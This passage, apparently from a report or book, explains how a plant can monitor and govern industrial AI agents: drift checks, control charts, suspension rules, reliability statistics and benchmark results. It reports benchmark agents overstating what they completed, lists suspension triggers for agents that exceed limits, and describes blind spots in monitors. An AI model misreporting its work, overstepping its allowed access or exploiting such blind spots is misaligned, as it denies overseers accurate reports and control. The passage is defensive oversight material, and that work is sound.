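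Vendors' updates are easy to miss because nobody at the plant has changed anything. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) makes this point about banks, where a model that passed its tests yesterday may run on different weights today. A plant can ask the vendor to keep the version fixed. It can also record the version with every output in case the vendor changes it anyway.

Ren and colleagues write that existing industrial agents still cannot adapt continually as data drifts and conditions change.

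### Automatic checks

| Check | What the invented plant measures | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Flat signals, and readings outside the range in the training data | A broken or replaced sensor, new feedstock |
| Alert rate | Alerts per week | A new source of false alerts, or an agent that has stopped detecting faults |
| Score distribution | The average score, and the share of scores just below the threshold | Drift that has caused few extra alerts so far |
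| Overrides | How often operators reject a suggestion or take over from an agent | Conditions the agent handles badly, or operators who no longer check |

The score distribution is useful because it includes every score, while the alert rate counts only the few above the threshold. In the earlier example, healthy pumps averaged 0.3 and failing ones 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5. If a software update lowers every score by 0.03, the share of failing pumps that cause no alert rises from 16% to 24%. The update can still look like an improvement, because the share of healthy pumps that cause an alert falls from 2.3% to 1.1%.

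Overrides are harder to interpret. If operators start taking over from the cooling agent twice as often, they have probably noticed something. If they stop taking over, the agent may have improved, or the operators may have stopped paying attention. For the advisory agent, the planted errors described earlier help distinguish between these two explanations.

Engineers can also set a drift check's threshold badly. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that compares 100 recent examples of an agent's stated reasoning with 500 reference examples. A common way to set the threshold is to split the reference examples in half and measure how much the halves differ by chance. But two groups of 250 differ less by chance than a group of 500 and a group of 100, so the threshold was too low. The monitor flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the top risk tier instead of the intended 5%.

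When Narayanan and Nagaraj instead drew random groups of the right sizes, the monitor passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. The data were synthetic and the drift was large, so results in a real plant will probably be less clear. They also acknowledge that a language model's stated reasoning may differ from what produced its answer.

### A control chart of weekly alerts

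After the repairs from the last review, the invented fleet sends 312 alerts in 13 weeks, an average of 24 a week. If alerts arrive independently, the standard deviation of a weekly count is the square root of its average, which gives the control limits:

*limits = average ± 3 × √average = 24 ± 14.7*

The engineers therefore investigate any week with fewer than 10 alerts or more than 38. The next five weeks look like this:

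| Week | Alerts | Result | What the engineers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | Within limits | – |
| 15 | 41 | Too many | Hot weather has raised the scores of one row of fans |
| 16 | 22 | Within limits | – |
| 17 | 19 | Within limits | – |
| 18 | 8 | Too few | A software update has lowered every score |

The daily sensor check found nothing wrong in week 18, because the sensors were working normally.

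People complain about a rise in alerts but may welcome a fall, which is the more expensive problem in this fleet. If the number of alerts doubles and all the extra ones are false, the needless inspections cost $48,000 a week. If the agent stops detecting faults altogether, the 1.8 faults it would have caught each week cost about $356,000.

With a steady average of 24 alerts a week, chance alone would put a weekly count outside the limits about once every five or six years. In practice, alerts tend to come in clusters, for example when one loose cable causes twenty, so engineers should check whether past weekly counts varied more than the formula assumes.

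The chart is also poor at detecting partial failures. If 100 of the 500 machines stop sending data, the average falls to about 19, and fewer than 1% of weeks would have under 10 alerts. Even if half the machines stopped, the chart would take about four weeks on average to show it. The plant therefore still needs the daily sensor check. The plant also replays a recorded fault through the agent every week, and if no alert appears, something is wrong even if the weekly count looks normal.

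### When average accuracy hides the difficult cases

Boston, Hanson and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) that a system with an average accuracy of 87% may do well on routine tasks but fail unpredictably on the complex ones that carry the most risk. Frequent, easy cases dominate the average.

Suppose 90% of an agent's cases are routine and the rest are difficult. If it gets 95% of the routine cases and 15% of the difficult ones right, its overall accuracy is 87%. If its accuracy then rises to 96% on routine cases and falls to 6% on difficult ones, its overall accuracy is still 87%, although it now fails on nearly all the difficult cases, where the plant most needs help.

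The remedy is to report the difficult cases separately. For the distillation column, these might be feed changes, start-ups and periods with a faulty sensor. The figures will be uncertain because there will be few such cases, but they will be more useful than a precise average that hides them.

Boston and colleagues also measure how much results vary, since an agent that is sometimes excellent and sometimes terrible can have the same average as a steady one. They tested their monitoring on an early-stage system for auditing financial documents. The monitors could not tell documents with deliberately inserted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. A plant with a new agent should probably check for broken connections and missing data before it measures small changes in accuracy.

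### Early reviews, demotion and suspension

The invented plant uses these rules:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New feedstock, a replaced sensor or a major overhaul | Early review of the affected machines |
| Weekly alerts outside either control limit | Early review |
| A breakdown without a timely alert | Early review |
| Overrides at twice their usual rate for two weeks | Early review |
| Process conditions outside those in the agent's tests | The agent may only advise until engineers have tested it in the new conditions |
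| Repeated serious errors in one kind of situation | The agent loses authority in that situation |
| A new model version, a changed prompt or wider access, without approval | Suspension until engineers have tested and approved the change |
| Failure of a sensor or safeguard on which the agent's tier depends | Suspension |
| An attempt to exceed a limit or use a forbidden system | Suspension |
| A safety shutdown that the agent may have caused | Suspension |

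An early review covers only the event and the machines it affects, so it can take hours instead of weeks. If it took weeks, engineers would have a reason to ignore the trigger.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use a similar graduated response. In their scheme, moderate drift leads to a human review while the agent keeps working. They take the agent out of service if drift is large or if moderate drift lasts too long. They also suspend an agent whenever the vendor changes its language model, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. For a plant, it may be easier to keep the old version running while engineers test the new one.

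An agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, allows an agent's authority to narrow when the evidence is poor or the plant is in an abnormal state, but not to widen because the model claims that a broader action is necessary. This rule also makes sense for a real plant, since an agent that has misunderstood the situation may still make a persuasive case for broader action.

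Suspending an agent can create new problems. The fallback controller takes over when the cooling agent stops, but the vibration agent has no fallback, so the technicians have to measure the pumps more often until it returns to service.

Other agents may also depend on the one that stopped. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that relied on it directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept running. In the invented plant, suspending the cooling agent on one reactor stops the coordinating agent from starting new batches there, because its plans assume the cooling agent is working.

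### How much a clean record proves

Promotion can mean giving an agent more authority or reviewing it less often. If the advisory agent gets permission to apply its own steam settings, it moves from tier 2 to tier 3 and needs more supervision. If it keeps the same authority but has a clean record, the plant might review it less often. Either way, someone has to decide how long a record the agent needs before it is promoted.

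Suppose serious failures happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e^(−λT)*. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

*e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ T*

This is the 95% upper bound. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 hours, the plant needs 30,000 hours without a failure, or 3.4 years for one agent running continuously. Any failure along the way makes the wait longer:

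| Failures so far | Hours needed to show fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 47,400 | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 63,000 | 7.2 years |

One failure in 10,000 hours is one every 14 months, which is unimpressive for a reactor. By the same formula, one trouble-free year, like the one reported for the butadiene column in Yokkaichi, rules out only failure rates above about three a year.

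The reasoning about planted errors also applies to individual decisions. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten clean approvals in a row cannot exclude a true failure rate as high as 25.9%. They work for Pheo, which makes a system for controlling what software agents may do, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

The invented advisory agent makes 72 suggestions a day, so in just over four days it could collect 299 clean ones, enough to suggest an error rate below 1%. But if the feed hardly changed in that time, those suggestions mostly show how the agent performs under one set of conditions. The plant should also judge whether a suggestion was clean by the purity measurements that followed rather than by operator approval, because an operator who approves everything would produce a perfect approval record.

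Confidence also depends on assessors' prior beliefs, which Bayesian methods make explicit. In examples from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), a conservative measure of confidence approaches certainty as failure-free operation accumulates, but levels off below certainty if there have been failures.

### Pooling many agents

A hundred agents that each run for 300 hours accumulate 30,000 hours in under two weeks. That total is as good evidence as 3.4 years from one agent only if the agents run the same software in similar conditions, fail independently, and work at sites that would all notice and report a failure.

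These assumptions often fail. No agent in the pool has run through a winter or long enough for its sensors to age. If all 100 share a weakness, such as misreading a particular alarm, they may all pass until that alarm appears and then fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a cautious Bayesian method for results that may depend on one another, and the method can also account for how similar software has performed. This is better than adding up the hours, but engineers still have to judge how similar the sites are. As with detection rates, they should also look at each site separately before combining the records.

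An update weakens the record because the hours were collected on the old version. The nuclear regulators warn that earlier evidence of performance can quickly become obsolete when a system changes. If a vendor updates the model every 13 weeks, one agent can collect at most 2,184 hours on each version, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about one a month. The plant would need 14 similar agents to reach 30,000 hours before the next update.

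If the old and new versions produce nearly identical outputs on the same stored data, engineers can reasonably give the new version some credit for the old one's record. The credit should not be full, because the cases where the outputs differ may be the rare ones that matter.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent receives live data and makes decisions, but nobody carries them out. Engineers compare its decisions with what the operators or the existing system did. This lets them safely find out whether the agent can handle real sensors, how often it would have reached its limits, and where it disagrees with experienced people.

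*Owner-Harm* (2026) reports an example from computer security. Nous, a system that blocks harmful actions by software agents, ran alongside an older rule-based system for more than 11 days and 30,204 calls. The two agreed 99.47% of the time. Nous flagged 157 cases that the old system had allowed, and wrongly blocked four that the old system had correctly allowed. Nous then became the main system, with no reported problems afterwards.

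The agreement figure offers limited reassurance because most calls were probably harmless, and two systems can easily agree about those. The 161 disagreements are more important evidence, but the system's own developer reviewed them, checked only a sample of the 157, and knew what Nous had decided. The paper acknowledges that this could have biased the results. A plant should give the disagreements to a reviewer who did not build the agent and does not know which decision came from it.

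Shadow operation works best for a monitoring agent, because its alerts would not have changed the process. It is a much weaker test of an agent that controls something, for the same reason that replays are. If the cooling agent would have set the flow to 80 but the existing controller sets it to 90, the next temperature reading reflects 90, so a series of small mistakes that would have overheated the reactor may never appear.

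Shadow operation also cannot show whether operators would notice a failure and take over in time. Engineers need to test that in a simulator, and then in a live trial within narrow limits.

### What industrial benchmarks measure

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, so it produces results much sooner than an operating record. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 maintenance questions about chillers and air-handling units in a data centre. In one, the agent is told to forecast a chiller's energy use and should realise that it cannot, because the chiller was switched off. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks, but only 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance. Agents overstated what they had completed in 122 cases across 881 recorded runs.

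Those models are now old, but the benchmark also revealed a problem that newer models do not remove. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) covers a competition with 149 registered teams. In the part that tested how agents carry out a plan, scores on public and hidden tasks were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.13 among 13 teams. The public leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45% on the hidden tasks, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. Each phase had only 11 tasks, so the leader's fall corresponds to three tasks. That is weak evidence that the leader was bad, but a good reason not to buy an agent just because it came first.

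A score also depends on the system around the model. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, raised GPT-4's result on AssetOpsBench from 65% to 82–83% by organising the plant data differently. Their hand-written rules, with no language model, reached 99%. They wrote those rules for this benchmark's types of question, so the 99% is weak evidence of how the rules would perform elsewhere.

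The newest results are more impressive. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents two hours to build a model that predicts faults, wear or remaining life, then tested it mostly on machines the agent had never seen. The score is the share of a simple baseline's error that the new model removes, averaged over 24 datasets:

| Agent | Average score | Runs worse than the baseline |
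|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 (can run on a plant's own hardware) | 16.5 | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 (can run on a plant's own hardware) | 14.3 | 27.6% |

Chen and colleagues also tested 30 implementations of published methods on four datasets, and only six beat GPT-6 Astra's own design. A plant could soon have an agent build a separate fault detector for every machine. But two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on one dataset. The main score also counts a model far worse than the baseline as zero. When Chen and colleagues let scores go down to −100, Kimi K3 moved ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although the difference was within the noise. Each detector an agent builds is also a new model with no operating record.

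An agent might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling but still recommend an action that breaks a procedure or relies on a faulty flow meter. Misra and colleagues therefore judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis and give no overall score to an action that fails any essential check. They also state that no result from their framework is permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

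Benchmarks can also contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found them in widely used general benchmarks, at rates from 2% in one to 42% in another. AI judges are another source of error. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite an industrial benchmark on which AI judges agreed with one another less than human experts did. They propose ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new tasks, for example from chillers to hydraulic pumps, but say there is still too little evidence to confirm their position.

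A benchmark is useful for rejecting weak agents and choosing which ones to try. It cannot replace an operating record, because it does not include the plant's ageing sensors, its operators or months of slow change. Wrong answers on a benchmark also do no damage that anyone could learn from.

### Can an agent earn its autonomy?

Many writers on agents, including Manditereza and Bengio and colleagues, think agents should earn autonomy by performing well. The nuclear regulators are much more sceptical about what performance can prove. They wrote in 2024 that there was no way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe.

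The number produced by the 3/*T* formula applies only to one version of the agent, in conditions like those it has already met. It does not give the probability of failure with next year's feedstock or after an update. The formula therefore does not refute the regulators' objection, which is still strong wherever a single failure could be catastrophic.

They rely on the design of the whole system. If an agent causes a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours and an independent safety system fails once in 1,000 demands, a dangerous failure happens about once in 10 million hours (more than 1,000 years). Most of that protection comes from the safety system, and engineers know how to test such systems.

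Some kinds of action should never become automatic, however good the agent's record. In Taneja and Weber's system, this rule applies to 13 of the 33 kinds of action. For other actions, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which deals with computer networks, proposes that each increase in autonomy should come with stronger checks, a more controlled rollout and clearer triggers for undoing changes. This design rule has no measurements to support it, but it fits physical plants well.

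Earned autonomy makes most sense where existing limits keep the cost of a failure low. Suppose the invented plant wants the advisory agent to apply its own steam settings. The engineers first set limits in the control system so that the worst setting can only produce impure product, which costs $10,000 to distil again. Direct control would save $4,000 a week, so it pays for itself if the agent fails less than once every two and a half weeks (420 hours). Showing that the failure rate is this low takes 1,260 hours (seven and a half weeks) without a failure. That period has to include several feed changes, and the agent starts with small adjustments on the day shift.

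The plant could give the cooling agent a wider range of flows in a similar way, as long as the reactor stays safe anywhere in that range. But no realistic record would justify removing the independent safety system. Together, the agent and the safety system have a rate of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show that the agent alone is as safe, the plant would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years.
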